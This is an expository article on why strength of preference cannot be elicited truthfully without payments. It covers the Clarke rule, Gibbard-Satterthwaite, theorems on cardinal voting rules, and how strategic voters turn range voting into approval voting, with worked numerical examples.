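# Why Strength of Preference Cannot Be Elicited Truthfully Without Payments

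## Strength of preference, truthful reporting and the role of payments

Strength of preference, or preference intensity, is how much a person cares which of several options a group chooses. Majority voting ignores it, because a ballot counts the same whether the voter is desperate for one result or barely minds. Any scheme that gives more weight to people who care more has to find out who they are, and often the only way is to ask. If the answers affect the outcome, people may gain by exaggerating. Research in mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies procedures for self-interested people with private information, has found that whether a group can avoid this depends largely on whether the procedure can charge people money.

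### The intensity problem

Kendall and Carey (1968), in *The “Intensity” Problem and Democratic Theory*, begin with two couples deciding what to do after dinner. They can play bridge, go to the cinema, listen to chamber music or sit and chat. Three of the four have only mild preferences. Mr Smith is tired, has listened to chamber music all afternoon, and wants to chat; he would do anything else only grudgingly. Some theorists would let Mr Smith have his way even if the other three wanted bridge, since they would not much mind giving in and it would avoid a quarrel.

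The same case arises in politics when a bare majority slightly prefers one policy and an almost equally large minority very strongly prefers another. The political scientist Robert Dahl, whom Kendall and Carey quote, thought that probably nobody would defend majority rule in every such case. Buchanan and Tullock, in their chapter *Simple Majority Voting*, call it a serious defect that a passionate opponent and a mild supporter count equally. They argue that both could be better off if the opponent could trade something for the supporter's vote.

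Whether intense preferences deserve extra weight is a moral question, and Kendall and Carey rejected the view that such preferences should prevail merely because they are intense. The theorems on truthful reporting address only whether a group that wants to know how strongly its members feel can find out. Mr Smith's friends can see that he is tired, but someone running a decision for a thousand strangers sees only what they write, and they can all claim to care enormously.

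### What a report can contain

The alternatives are the options from which the group makes one shared choice. In an ordinal report, a person ranks the alternatives without showing how much they prefer one to another. In a cardinal report, the person gives each alternative a number to show how strongly they prefer it to the others.

The numbers in a cardinal report must mean more than a ranking. Suppose somebody labels four outcomes 0, 2, 4 and 5 only to show their order. An even chance of the outcomes labelled 2 and 4 averages 3, and an even chance of those labelled 0 and 5 averages 2.5, so the first gamble looks better. Changing the top label from 5 to 10 keeps the same order, but the second gamble then averages 5 and looks better than the first.

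John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, following an earlier idea of Frank Ramsey's, avoided this problem in 1944 by inferring utility from choices among lotteries. A lottery here assigns a probability to each alternative, with the probabilities adding up to 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates the method with a traveller who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. The odds in a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam are adjusted until the traveller is indifferent between the lottery and Bangkok for certain. If that happens when Cardiff has a 3/4 chance, Bangkok's utility is 0.75 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1.

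The end points are arbitrary. If Amsterdam is set at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok gets 4, and the new numbers describe the traveller's preferences exactly as well as the old ones, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit describe the same temperatures. In general, if *u* is a correct set of utilities for a person, so is *au* + *b* for any positive *a* and any *b*, because both rank every possible lottery the same way by expected utility, which is the sum of each alternative's utility multiplied by its probability. Von Neumann-Morgenstern utility is therefore fixed only up to a change of zero and unit.

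To settle on one version, researchers often use normalised utility, which gives each person's worst alternative 0 and their best 1. In *Truthful Approximations to Range Voting*, Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen (2018) add up these utilities to measure how good an outcome is for the group. They concede that the choice is arguably ad hoc. They defend it by arguing that range voting, in which voters score every alternative on a fixed scale and the highest total wins, is meant to maximise the same sum.

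Normalising preserves within-person intensity but removes between-person intensity. Within-person intensity is how large one person's preference gaps are relative to each other, such as how close Bangkok comes to Cardiff for a single traveller. Between-person intensity is how much one person cares about the outcome compared with another person. Suppose two travellers both report 0 for Amsterdam, 0.75 for Bangkok and 1 for Cardiff. One would be thrilled to go to Cardiff and miserable in Amsterdam. The other finds all three cities rather dull, and Cardiff the least dull. They would still make the same choices among all lotteries over the three cities.

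The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* describes this situation as cardinal measurability with no interpersonal comparability. One can compare gaps within one person's scale, but not between different people's scales. Adding up utilities across people requires a common unit, so that a gain of one unit means the same for everybody. Normalisation imposes one by counting the distance from worst to best as exactly 1 for each person. That distance is then 1 for Mr Smith and 1 for each of his three companions who do not much mind. His case was special mostly because of between-person intensity, which a normalised report leaves out.

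### Rules and truthful reporting

A rule is a procedure that turns everyone's reports into an alternative or a lottery; economists also call it a mechanism. A rule is strategy-proof if no one can ever gain, in expected utility, by a false report, whatever the others report. Written out for one participant, the condition is that

expected utility from the true report ≥ expected utility from any other report,

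for every set of true preferences the participant might have and every combination of reports from the rest. The computer scientist Nisan, in *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)*, uses "incentive compatible" and "truthful" for the same property. It is a strict demand. In return, participants under a strategy-proof rule need no guesses about how others will vote, and the designer needs none about what participants believe.

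Strategy-proofness alone is easy to achieve. A rule that always picks the first alternative on the list, regardless of the reports, gives nobody a reason to lie. Unanimity excludes such rules by requiring that an alternative everyone ranks first be chosen with certainty. Majority voting between two alternatives satisfies both conditions, though it makes no use of strength of preference. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen point out that it also maximises the sum of normalised utilities. This is because, with two alternatives, every voter's normalised stake is 1, so the sum is the number of voters who prefer the chosen alternative.

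With three or more alternatives, voters can report the sizes of the gaps between them, and a rule could in principle respond to those gaps. *Continuity and Incentive Compatibility in Cardinal Voting Mechanisms* (Ehlers, Majumdar and colleagues, 2016) gives a short argument showing that a rule that involves no chance cannot do so and stay strategy-proof. Suppose a voter ranks A above B above C and, with the other reports held fixed, two sets of numbers consistent with this ranking lead to different outcomes, the first to A and the second to B. A voter whose true numbers are the second set would then submit the first and get A, which that voter prefers however small the gap. So the outcome can depend on the voter's ranking but not on the sizes of the gaps. The argument fails if the outcome can be a lottery, because two people with the same ranking may disagree about which of two lotteries is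 better.

By the revelation principle, a direct and truthful rule can achieve whatever an indirect procedure achieves when everyone has a best strategy. Several rounds of bidding, or a questionnaire that never asks about intensity directly, therefore cannot get around the impossibility result.

The proof starts with any procedure in which each participant has a plan that is best whatever the others do. That plan may involve distortion. For example, a person whose true figure is 5 may always do best to write 50. The procedure is then replaced with a direct rule, under which participants report their preferences to a clerk, who works out each person's best plan from the report, carries it out in the old procedure and announces the result. A person whose figure is 5 has no reason to report 6, because the clerk would then carry out the best plan for someone whose figure is 6, and that cannot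 be better for this person than their own best plan. The direct rule is therefore strategy-proof, and it produces the same outcomes as the old procedure.

Allan Gibbard formulated the first version of the principle in 1973, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), the background paper for that year's economics prize, and several others extended it to weaker notions of a best strategy. The principle makes impossibility results much easier to prove, because a proof that no direct strategy-proof rule has some property also covers every auction, negotiation or multi-stage ballot in which everyone has a best strategy. Indirect procedures are still useful in practice. Nisan notes that a procedure with several rounds can require much less communication than a full statement of preferences.

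### How the Clarke rule makes exaggeration costly

A side payment is a transfer of money, or of something else valued outside the decision, that depends on what people report. Nisan illustrates its effect with a single item that should go to whoever values it most. If the item is free, everyone overstates its value. If the winner pays their own bid, bidders understate, hoping to win for less. If the winner pays the second-highest bid, neither overstating nor understating helps, because a person's bid affects whether they win but not the price they pay. William Vickrey described this auction in 1961.

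According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, economists before 1970 generally believed that a group could not provide public goods efficiently, since people would hide what the goods were worth to them. In *Multipart Pricing of Public Goods*, Clarke (1971) proposed charges that remove the reason to hide it, and Theodore Groves independently arrived at a similar scheme. Under the Clarke rule, the group chooses the alternative with the highest total reported value, and each person pays a charge equal to any loss their report imposes on the others.

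Suppose three people must choose between A and B. Ann values A over B by 10 dollars, and Bob and Cy each value B over A by 4. A majority vote would select B. The Clarke rule selects A because Ann's 10 exceeds Bob and Cy's combined 8. Without Ann's report, B would have won and Bob and Cy would have been better off by 8 in total, so Ann pays 8 and keeps a net gain of 2. Bob and Cy pay nothing because neither of their reports changed the result. If Bob exaggerates and reports 7, B wins by 11 to 10. Without his report, A would have won by 10 to 4, so he pays the net 6 that the other two lose. Since he values B over A by only 4, exaggerating leaves him 2 dollars worse off than reporting truthfully.

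The table sets out these reports and three others. It counts the alternative that a person likes less as worth 0 to that person.

| Reports | Total for A | Total for B | Winner | Payments | Net result at true values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All truthful | 10 | 8 | A | Ann 8 | Ann +2 |
| Bob reports 7 | 10 | 11 | B | Bob 6, Cy 3 | Bob −2, Cy +1 |
| Ann reports 7 | 7 | 8 | B | Bob 3, Cy 3 | Ann 0, Bob +1, Cy +1 |
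| Ann reports 100 | 100 | 8 | A | Ann 8 | Ann +2 |
| Bob and Cy both report 11 | 10 | 22 | B | None | Bob +4, Cy +4 |

Ann gains nothing by reporting 100 and forgoes a gain of 2 by reporting 7. The general reason is how her payment is calculated. Let *S*(*x*) be the total that everyone except Ann reports for alternative *x*, and let *v*(*x*) be Ann's true value for it. If the group chooses *x*, Ann pays the largest value of *S* over all alternatives, minus *S*(*x*). Her net result is *v*(*x*) + *S*(*x*) minus the largest value of *S*, which her report cannot change, so she wants the group to choose the alternative with the largest *v* + *S*. The rule chooses the alternative with the largest sum of *S* and her reported values, so reporting truthfully gets her the choice she wants.

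The last row of the table shows that strategy-proofness protects only against one person lying alone. If Bob and Cy both report 11, neither report is decisive by itself, so neither pays, and they get B for free. Clarke's analysis assumed that the group could prohibit such side arrangements. Tideman and Tullock (1976), whose *A New and Superior Process for Making Social Choices* brought the mechanism to a wider audience, admit that suitably designed coalitions can exploit it, as they can every other voting process that the two knew of.

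Another drawback is that the money has to leave the group. Suppose Bob and Cy shared Ann's 8 equally, so that Bob received 4. Bob could then report 5 instead of 4, which would leave the outcome unchanged but raise Ann's charge to 9 and his share to 4.50. Compensating the losers would likewise tempt them to overstate their losses. But if the 8 goes to outsiders or is wasted, the three people gain only 2 in total, whereas a majority vote for B would have given them 8. Tideman and Tullock expect the problem to fade as the group grows, because in a large electorate a single report rarely changes the result and total charges are tiny or zero.

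### What payments assume, and why groups often exclude them

In the Clarke rule, money puts a price on a strong report and provides the common unit that von Neumann-Morgenstern utility lacks. Both functions depend on quasilinear utility, the assumption that a person's overall utility is the money value of the chosen alternative plus the money they have, so that an extra dollar is always worth the same to them.

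Tideman and Tullock show how this can fail even for one person. A voter might pay 22 dollars to have B instead of C, and 32 to have A instead of B, but only 50, not 54, to have A instead of C. The voter is poorer after paying 22 to get from C to B, and so will offer less to get from B to A. A single number for each alternative cannot express this, so the voter has to approximate. Clarke avoided the difficulty by assuming that a person's income has no effect on demand for the public good. The approximation is probably harmless for small sums, but much less so where the decision concerns somebody's home or health.

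A more basic objection is that people differ in wealth. The rule measures willingness to pay, and a rich person may offer a large sum for something that matters little to them. If Ann is so much richer than the other two that 10 dollars mean to her what 1 dollar means to them, the Clarke rule still selects A, even though on a common scale of strength of preference the comparison is 1 against 8. Her report of what she would pay is truthful, but it doesn't show how much she cares compared with the others. Tideman and Tullock present their results as holding for a given distribution of wealth. They also accept that, without constitutional limits, the process could let a group turn a person's house into a park whenever the others reported a larger gain than the occupant's loss.

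For reasons like these, many institutions rule out payments altogether. Ehlers and colleagues cite ethical reasons for school places and kidney exchange, and institutional reasons for voting. Most countries forbid payment for organs, and public schools generally do not sell places to the highest bidder. Charging influential voters would give wealth an open role in elections, which equal suffrage is supposed to prevent. Some people also cannot put a meaningful money value on a kidney.

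Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that without payments, if at least three alternatives can win and people may rank them in any order, the only strategy-proof rule that doesn't use chance is dictatorship, in which one pre-selected person always gets their favourite. If people are to give something up when they report a strong preference, it must then come from the decision itself or from other decisions. They can give up some chance of an outcome they like in a lottery, which is the possibility Hylland's theorem addresses, or influence over other issues when they have a fixed budget of votes.

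## Why reports cannot reveal who cares more

Suppose two people face the same three alternatives. The first person's utilities, *u*, are 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. The second person's are 10*u*, or 20, 10 and 0. If both use the same unit, the second person has ten times as much at stake. Yet both rank all lotteries over the alternatives in the same order, because multiplying utilities by ten does not change how a person ranks lotteries.

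A rule without side payments can reward people only through the chosen outcome. With the other participants' reports held fixed, each report a person could make leads to a particular lottery (an alternative chosen for certain counts as a lottery too). A person with utility *u* and a person with utility 10*u* rank those lotteries identically, so any report that is best for one is best for the other. If reporting 10*u* led to a better lottery than reporting *u*, the first person would also report 10*u*.

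A strategy-proof rule can treat a person with utilities *u* differently from a person with utilities 10*u* only when neither minds which treatment they get. Let *L* be the lottery that follows a report of *u*, and *M* the lottery that follows a report of 10*u*. Under a strategy-proof rule, the first person must like *L* at least as much as *M*, and the second must like *M* at least as much as *L*. Since they rank all lotteries the same way, both must be indifferent between the two. Setting aside such indifference, *Optimization-friendly generic mechanisms without money* (2021) treats a person's utilities as a direction without a length, so that reports of *u* and 2*u* should lead to the same result.

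The argument does not apply to money, because money's value to a person does not grow with their stake in the outcome. Under the Clarke rule, Ann gained by paying 8 because she valued A over B by 10. Someone with a tenth of her stake would lose by paying 8, so the charge distinguishes that person from Ann.

### Sixty mild supporters and forty strong opponents

Suppose 100 people must choose between A and B. Sixty prefer A by 1 unit and forty prefer B by 3, where a unit means the same for everyone. Counting the less-liked alternative as 0, the true totals are 60 for A and 120 for B. The group asks each person to report a number from 0 to 10 for each alternative and picks the one with the higher total.

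If everyone reports truthfully, B wins. But an A supporter who reports 10 instead of 1 adds 9 to A's total, which can only help A. If seven A supporters do this, A's total rises to 123 and A wins. The B supporters have the same reason to report 10 instead of 3. Once everyone reports 10, no B supporter can go higher, and A wins by 600 to 400 in what is in effect a majority vote. Raising the cap to 100 would make the totals 6,000 and 4,000. With no cap, nobody would have a best report, because a larger one would always be available.

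People can still gain by exaggerating if the rule instead chooses each alternative with a probability equal to its share of all reported utility. Ehlers and colleagues prove that this rule is not strategy-proof. Here, truthful reports would give A a chance of 60/180, or one in three. If a single A supporter reports 10, that rises to 69/189, about 36.5%. If everyone reports 10, A's chance is 60%, the same as if one person drawn at random made the decision.

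The exaggeration clearly hurts the B supporters, but people who do not yet know which side they will be on can all lose from it. *The Winner-Take-All Dilemma* (Kikuchi and Koriyama, 2022) studies groups that each hold a block of votes, such as American states in the Electoral College. A state that splits 51 to 49 has a weaker collective preference than one that splits 80 to 20. Yet if every group holds less than half of all the votes, each does best to cast its whole block for its majority's choice.

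In one of their examples, Florida and New York have 29 votes each, Wyoming has 3, and every margin of victory within a state is equally likely. A state's payoff is the share of its voters who like the national result minus the share who dislike it. If each state casts all its votes for its own winner, each has an expected payoff of 0.250. If the sum of the three margins decides the result instead, with the states counting equally, each expects 0.271. All three would gain if they all reported their margins honestly, but each would then be tempted to overstate its own.

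### What a truthful rule can use when there are two alternatives

With two alternatives, the scale argument has no gap. Take two people who both prefer A to B, the first by *d* and the second by *e*, with *d* and *e* positive. Hold everyone else's reports fixed, and let *p* be the probability of A after a report of *d*, and *q* the probability after a report of *e*. The first person must not gain by reporting *e*, so *d*(*p* − *q*) ≥ 0, which means *p* is at least as large as *q*. The second must not gain by reporting *d*, so *e*(*q* − *p*) ≥ 0, which means *q* is at least as large as *p*. The two probabilities are therefore equal. Neither person could be indifferent between two different probabilities of A, because someone who prefers A always wants a higher chance of it.

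A strategy-proof rule for two alternatives can thus use only the direction of each person's preference. Schmitz and Tröger (2010), in *The (Sub-)Optimality of the Majority Rule*, identify all such rules that also treat participants alike. By changing participants' reports one at a time, they show that an alternative's chance of being chosen can depend only on how many people prefer each alternative, and can never fall as its supporters increase. Conversely, every rule that meets these two conditions is strategy-proof.

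The table applies four of these rules to the 60–40 example and to a version with the strengths swapped, where the sixty A supporters have a preference strength of 3 and the forty B supporters have a strength of 1. The last two columns show the group's expected total true utility.

| Rule | Chance of A | Total if the 60 care by 1 and the 40 by 3 | Total if the 60 care by 3 and the 40 by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
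| Majority rule | 100% | 60 | 180 |
| A needs a two-thirds majority | 0% | 120 | 40 |
| Coin toss unless one side has two-thirds | 50% | 90 | 110 |
| Random dictatorship, with equal chances | 60% | 84 | 124 |

Random dictatorship draws one person and picks that person's favourite. Each rule gives A the same chance in both versions. The two-thirds requirement produces the better result in the first version, but only by luck, since it also blocks A when A's supporters care more.

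A designer may still know something about intensity from other sources. Schmitz and Tröger mention situations in which members of a small minority are likely to care more about the decision than members of the majority. They find that in some of these situations the coin-toss rule gives everybody a higher expected utility than majority rule, judged before people learn which side they are on. The designer has to choose the threshold in advance, from general knowledge of such decisions, and cannot adjust it to what people report about this one. Azrieli, Jain and Kim (2025) found in *Anonymous voting in a heterogeneous society* that some groups of three or more can use reported intensity if truthfulness only has to hold on average, but they note that requiring strategy-proofness would rule this out.

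### Three or more alternatives

With a third alternative, a person can be indifferent between two different lotteries. Ehlers and colleagues worked out how much room this leaves in their 2016 working paper, which appeared in a journal in 2020 as *Continuity and incentive compatibility in cardinal mechanisms*. They begin with an example for a person who ranks A above B above C, and it uses only two lotteries:

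- *L* gives A a chance of 1/4, B 1/4 and C 1/2.
- *M* gives B a chance of 3/4 and C 1/4.

Switching from *M* to *L* moves a quarter of the probability from B up to A and another quarter from B down to C. The person gains a quarter of the gap between A and B, and loses a quarter of the gap between B and C. So *L* is better if the upper gap is larger, *M* is better if the lower gap is larger, and they are equally good if B lies halfway between A and C.

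The rule gives the person *L* in the first case and *M* in the second. If B lies exactly halfway, it gives *M* when the distance from A to C is more than 1, and *L* otherwise. The table shows the results for six sets of utilities.

| Utilities for A, B, C | Expected utility of *L* | Expected utility of *M* | Lottery received |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 | *M* |
| 1, 0.5, 0 | 0.375 | 0.375 | *L* |
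| 2, 1.2, 0 | 0.80 | 0.90 | *M* |
| 1, 0.6, 0 | 0.40 | 0.45 | *M* |
| 2, 0.8, 0 | 0.70 | 0.60 | *L* |
| 1, 0.4, 0 | 0.35 | 0.30 | *L* |

The rule is strategy-proof, because everyone gets the lottery they prefer or is indifferent. It also responds to scale, since (2, 1, 0) and (1, 0.5, 0) lead to different lotteries although the first is double the second. But this is possible only because both people are indifferent between *L* and *M*. Someone with utilities (2, 1, 0) could report (1, 0.5, 0) and lose nothing, so the rule gives them no incentive to reveal how much they care. When B's utility is not halfway between the other two, as in the other four rows, doubling the utilities doesn't change the lottery.

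Their first theorem shows that every strategy-proof rule must give the same lottery to *u* and to *au* + *b*, for any positive *a* and any *b*, except on a set of utilities with zero volume. In the example, if we set C at 0 and plot the utilities of A and B on a plane, the exceptions all lie on the line where B is worth half as much as A. A line has no area, so utilities drawn from any smooth probability distribution have zero probability of falling on it.

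The proof uses a truthful person's expected utility as a function of their true utilities. With the other reports fixed, a strategy-proof rule gives each person the best lottery they could get by any report. Each lottery's expected utility is linear in the person's utilities, so the best available value is a maximum of linear functions and is therefore convex. Its slope, wherever it is smooth, is the lottery the person receives. Multiplying all the utilities by a positive number *a* multiplies this value by *a* but leaves the slope unchanged, so the person receives the same lottery. The argument can fail only at kinks, where lotteries tie, and the kinks of a convex function form a set of zero volume.

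The second theorem removes the exceptions by adding a limited continuity condition: a small change in a person's numbers that leaves their ranking the same must change the lottery only slightly. The example breaks this condition because lowering B from 1 to 0.99 in the first row switches the lottery from *M* to *L*. Under the condition, scale never affects the lottery. Every exceptional set of utilities has unexceptional ones arbitrarily close to it, and since scale has no effect at those, continuity means it has no effect at the exceptional set either.

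Ehlers and colleagues regard this as a natural requirement, and majority voting satisfies it, since its outcome changes only when somebody's ranking does. But the condition is stronger than it looks. It excludes every rule that offers finitely many lotteries and lets the sizes of a person's gaps select among them, because the outcome of such a rule has to jump somewhere as those gaps change. This exclusion matters little for the question of who cares more, because the first theorem already limits the effect of scale to ties.

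The third theorem also rules out within-person intensity. It requires uniform continuity, meaning that a single margin of error must work across the whole range of utilities. Suppose one person reports (1, 0.9, 0), so B is nearly as good as A, and another reports (1, 0.1, 0), so B is nearly as bad as C. Dividing both reports by 1,000 gives (0.001, 0.0009, 0) and (0.001, 0.0001, 0), which differ by only 0.0008. The second theorem implies that this division changes neither person's lottery, while uniform continuity requires almost identical reports to lead to almost identical lotteries. Dividing by ever larger numbers brings the reports arbitrarily close together, so the original lotteries must have been the same, and the outcome can depend only on rankings.

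This last condition is much harder to defend. Heo and Manjunath (2025), in *Ordinality in Random Allocation*, call it a strong property and say its strength comes from utilities scaled down towards zero. The two shrunken reports are close only if the absolute size of the numbers is meaningful, and a rule that satisfies the second theorem already ignores absolute size. Heo and Manjunath study lotteries that assign one object to each person, and they require continuity only among normalised utilities. To show that such a rule must depend only on rankings, they also need efficiency and a condition that nobody can change what others receive without changing what they receive themselves. Their proof covers three people, and the question remains open for larger groups. Without uniform continuity, some strategy-proof lotteries respond to within-person intensity.

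All three theorems concern one person's report with the others held fixed. Ehlers and colleagues extend the second and third to a shared choice among many people by changing one person's report at a time, and they prove similar results for truthfulness on average.

### The case for a common scale

A natural objection is that a common scale already makes people comparable. If everyone grades the alternatives from 0 to 10, and 10 means the same to all of them, then a person who grades two alternatives 10 and 0 cares more about the choice between them than one who grades them 6 and 5. The group could then add up the grades without normalising them.

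People may not use such scales in the same way, even when they have no reason to exaggerate. In *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023) asked about 3,350 people questions designed to have the same objective answer for everyone, and found substantial differences in how they used the response scale. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2025) notes that economists who work with such surveys still disagree about whether "6 out of 10" means the same for one person as for another. Calibration questions may let researchers correct for these honest differences, but they would be a poor safeguard in a binding decision, because people who knew the correction affected their influence could distort their answers to those questions too.

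In some decisions, preferences can be measured in a unit that means the same for everyone. Ehlers and colleagues give the example of choosing where to build a public facility, where each resident's utility depends on the travel time to each site. Minutes can be compared between people in a way that grades of happiness may not be. But if only the resident knows the travel time, someone who lives six minutes nearer to one site than to another can claim the difference is an hour, and the scale argument applies as before. The group could check addresses and work out the travel times itself, but then it would no longer depend on the reports.

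The argument also holds when utilities have a fixed maximum. A person whose favourite is worth 8 out of 10 cannot report ten times their true utilities, but the rule must also work for people whose utilities are half as large, and they can report twice their true utilities. The theorems of Ehlers and colleagues still hold with such a maximum.

Dasgupta and Maskin (2020), in *Strategy-Proofness, Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives, and Majority Rule*, describe how grades on a shared scale can fail to show strength of preference in an election. A citizen thinks two candidates are both quite good and would honestly grade them 8 and 7 on a scale from 1 to 10. To give the first the best chance of winning, the citizen grades them 10 and 1 instead. Another citizen, who thinks the first candidate superb and the second dreadful, can honestly submit the same ballot. The two ballots therefore don't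 show which citizen cares more. Dasgupta and Maskin prove that, in a large electorate, any strategy-proof rule that almost always produces a clear winner must depend on rankings alone. They present this as support for the economist Kenneth Arrow, who argued in 1951 that offering a person a choice between two candidates can reveal which one they prefer, but that there is no reliable way to elicit how strongly they prefer it.

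The incentive to exaggerate remains even if the scale is comparable between people and the rule adds up the grades. *A General Impossibility Theorem on Pareto Efficiency and Bayesian Incentive Compatibility* (Kikuchi and Koriyama, 2023) assumes that everyone's true utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that the rule picks the alternative with the largest weighted sum. For anyone with no more than half of the total weight, raising their favourite to 1 and lowering their worst alternative to 0 never does harm, and it raises their expected utility whenever the others' reports are sufficiently unpredictable. If everybody does this, everyone's grades run from 0 to 1, and the reports lose the differences between people that the common scale was meant to preserve. Grading the alternatives in between is harder, because a higher grade for a second choice may help it defeat the worst alternative but may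 also help it defeat the favourite.

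## How strategic voters turn range voting into approval voting

Under range voting with scores from 0 to 10, someone who likes their second choice almost as much as their favourite can give it a 9, and someone who barely prefers it to the worst alternative can give it a 1. Approval voting is the same rule with only two scores, 0 and 1, so it cannot record this difference. But voters who want the best result for themselves have reason to give only 0s and 10s, and range voting then works like approval voting.

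### Why scores do not escape the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem

A voting rule that uses no chance, allows every ranking and lets at least three alternatives win is either a dictatorship or sometimes lets a voter get a better result by lying. This is the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, as given in the handbook chapter *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*. Most proofs are about rankings, and a score sheet contains more than a ranking, so applying the theorem to scores takes two steps.

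Ehlers and colleagues argue that if everyone else's scores are fixed, a strategy-proof rule without chance must choose the same winner for two score sheets with the same ranking, such as (10, 9, 0) and (10, 1, 0). Changing the voters' sheets one at a time therefore never changes the winner as long as everyone's ranking stays the same, so such a rule can use only the rankings.

The other step is the theorem for rankings, which is easiest to follow with two voters, Dana and Eli, and three alternatives that can all win. For any ranking Dana submits, Eli's menu is the set of alternatives he can still bring about. If the rule is strategy-proof, Eli gets the best item on his menu by reporting honestly. Dana's favourite, say A, must always be on the menu. Some pair of reports makes A win, and if Eli submits his report from that pair, Dana can get A, so her honest report must get it too. The rest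 of the menu can depend only on Dana's favourite. Otherwise two of her rankings with A at the top would give Eli different menus, and only one of them would contain, say, C. If Eli ranked C first and A second, Dana would get C with one ranking and A with the other, so she would misreport if her true ranking were the one that got her C.

Suppose that Eli's menu is A and B when Dana puts A first. If Dana ranks A, C, B and Eli ranks C, B, A, Eli gets B, the best item on his menu. But if Dana put C first, C would be on Eli's menu and would win. She prefers C to B, so she would gain by lying. The menu must therefore contain either A alone or all three alternatives. It must also be the same kind of menu whichever alternative Dana puts first. Suppose it were A alone when she puts A first, but everything when she puts B first. If she ranked B, A, C and Eli's favourite were C, her honest report would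 get her C, and she could get A by putting A first. So either Dana always gets her favourite or Eli always gets his. Induction extends the result to larger groups.

Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, proved a broader result. It covers any procedure in which participants' actions, of whatever kind, together determine the outcome without chance, including scoring with stars or percentages and scoring over several rounds. Of these, only procedures with at most two possible outcomes or a dictator can guarantee everyone, whatever their utilities, an action that is best whatever the others do. A dictator here is a participant who has, for each outcome, an action that forces it, as Vlek explains in the lecture slides *Allan Gibbard*.

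Under range voting, the middle scores are the difficult ones. Suppose a voter's honest scores for A, B and C are 10, 6 and 0, and the voter gives A 10 and C 0. The table shows how B's score affects the result in two situations.

| Score for B | Others' totals are A 50, B 55, C 30 | Others' totals are A 30, B 50, C 58 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A wins, 60 to 55 | C wins, 58 to 50 |
| 6 | B wins, 61 to 60 | C wins, 58 to 56 |
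| 10 | B wins, 65 to 60 | B wins, 60 to 58 |

The voter needs to score B below 5 when A and B are close, and above 8 when B and C are close. The honest score of 6 is wrong in both situations, and no other score is right in both.

### The pivot calculation

A voter in a large election doesn't know the totals from the other ballots and has to judge which close race is more likely. *A Theory of Voting Equilibria* (Myerson and Weber, 1993) models this judgement with pivot probabilities. The pivot probability *p*(i, j) is the chance that alternatives i and j are so nearly tied for first place that one ballot decides between them.

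Let *b*(i) be the score that a ballot gives to alternative i, and *u*(i) the voter's utility if i wins. The ballot moves i ahead of j by *b*(i) − *b*(j) points. The model takes the chance that this changes the winner from j to i to be proportional to the number of points, with *p*(i, j) as the constant. The change is worth *u*(i) − *u*(j) to the voter. Compared with abstaining, the expected gain from the ballot is therefore

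the sum, over all pairs i and j, of [*b*(i) − *b*(j)] × *p*(i, j) × [*u*(i) − *u*(j)].

Collecting everything that multiplies *b*(i) gives the value of one extra point for alternative i:

*w*(i) = the sum, over every other alternative j, of *p*(i, j) × [*u*(i) − *u*(j)].

*w*(i) does not depend on the scores, so the tenth point for an alternative is worth as much as the first. The voter should give i the maximum score if *w*(i) is positive and zero if it is negative. If *w*(i) is zero, every score is equally good, so in all three cases an extreme score is at least as good as any other.

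Suppose a voter's utilities for A, B and C are 1, 0.6 and 0. An extra point for A can only help, and an extra point for C can only hurt. For B, the calculation is

*w*(B) = *p*(A, B) × (0.6 − 1) + *p*(B, C) × (0.6 − 0) = 0.6 *p*(B, C) − 0.4 *p*(A, B).

This is positive when *p*(B, C) is more than two thirds of *p*(A, B). If the chance of a close race between A and B is 3 in 10,000, the voter should give B the maximum when the chance of one between B and C is 2.4 in 10,000, and zero when it is 1.5 in 10,000. An honest score of 6 out of 10 would achieve only 60% of the available gain in the first case and do 60% of the possible damage in the second.

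The formula assumes that voters care only about who wins, that they can ignore three-way ties because these are much rarer than two-way ties, and that a single ballot is too small to alter the pivot probabilities. These assumptions suit mass elections.

If voters know nothing about each other's intentions, they may treat all close races as equally likely. Weber (1995), in *Approval Voting*, shows that a voter's best ballot then gives full support to every alternative whose utility is above the voter's average across all alternatives. The voter above would approve B, since B's utility of 0.6 exceeds the average of about 0.53.

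With four or more alternatives, the best ballot may misrepresent the voter's ranking. Weber considers a voter who ranks A, B, C, D in that order and thinks a close race between A and B is as likely as one between C and D, with no other close race possible. That voter should give full scores to A and C and nothing to B and D, which places C above B even though the voter prefers B. This requires rather odd expectations, in which B is a serious rival to A but not to D, and C to D but not to A. Weber finds that if the relative chances of two alternatives being in contention are the same whoever the opponent is, the best ballot never scores an alternative above one the voter prefers.

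### Why adding scores leaves the possible winners unchanged

The pivot calculation concerns one voter, but when many voters move to the ends of the scale, the totals change, and so do the races that voters should expect to be close. Myerson and Weber therefore look for a voting equilibrium, in which each voter casts the best ballot given the races they expect to be close, and the resulting totals are consistent with those expectations. They assume that an alternative with a lower expected total is much less likely to be in a close race for first place than one with a higher total.

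Núñez and Laslier (2014), in *Preference Intensity Representation*, use this model to compare rules that add up points. They classify ballots by whether a voter could replace one with a mixture of others. A ballot is extremal if it is not a weighted average of other available ballots and does not give every alternative the same score. With scores from 0 to 3, the ballot (3, 1, 0) is not extremal because it is an average of (3, 0, 0) and (3, 3, 0), with weights of two thirds and one third. The extremal ballots in range voting are those that use only the top and bottom scores, each at least once. Dividing their scores by the top score gives exactly the extremal ballots of approval voting.

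A theorem on large elections establishes that two voting rules are strategically equivalent if their extremal ballots match after rescaling. Every equilibrium under one rule then has a counterpart under the other, with the same likely winners and the same pivot probabilities. Range voting is therefore strategically equivalent to approval voting in large elections, however many scores the scale has.

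An electorate that Weber describes, from the work with Myerson, illustrates the proof. The three groups of voters have the following utilities.

| Share of voters | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| 30% | 9 | 10 | 0 |
| 40% | 0 | 0 | 10 |

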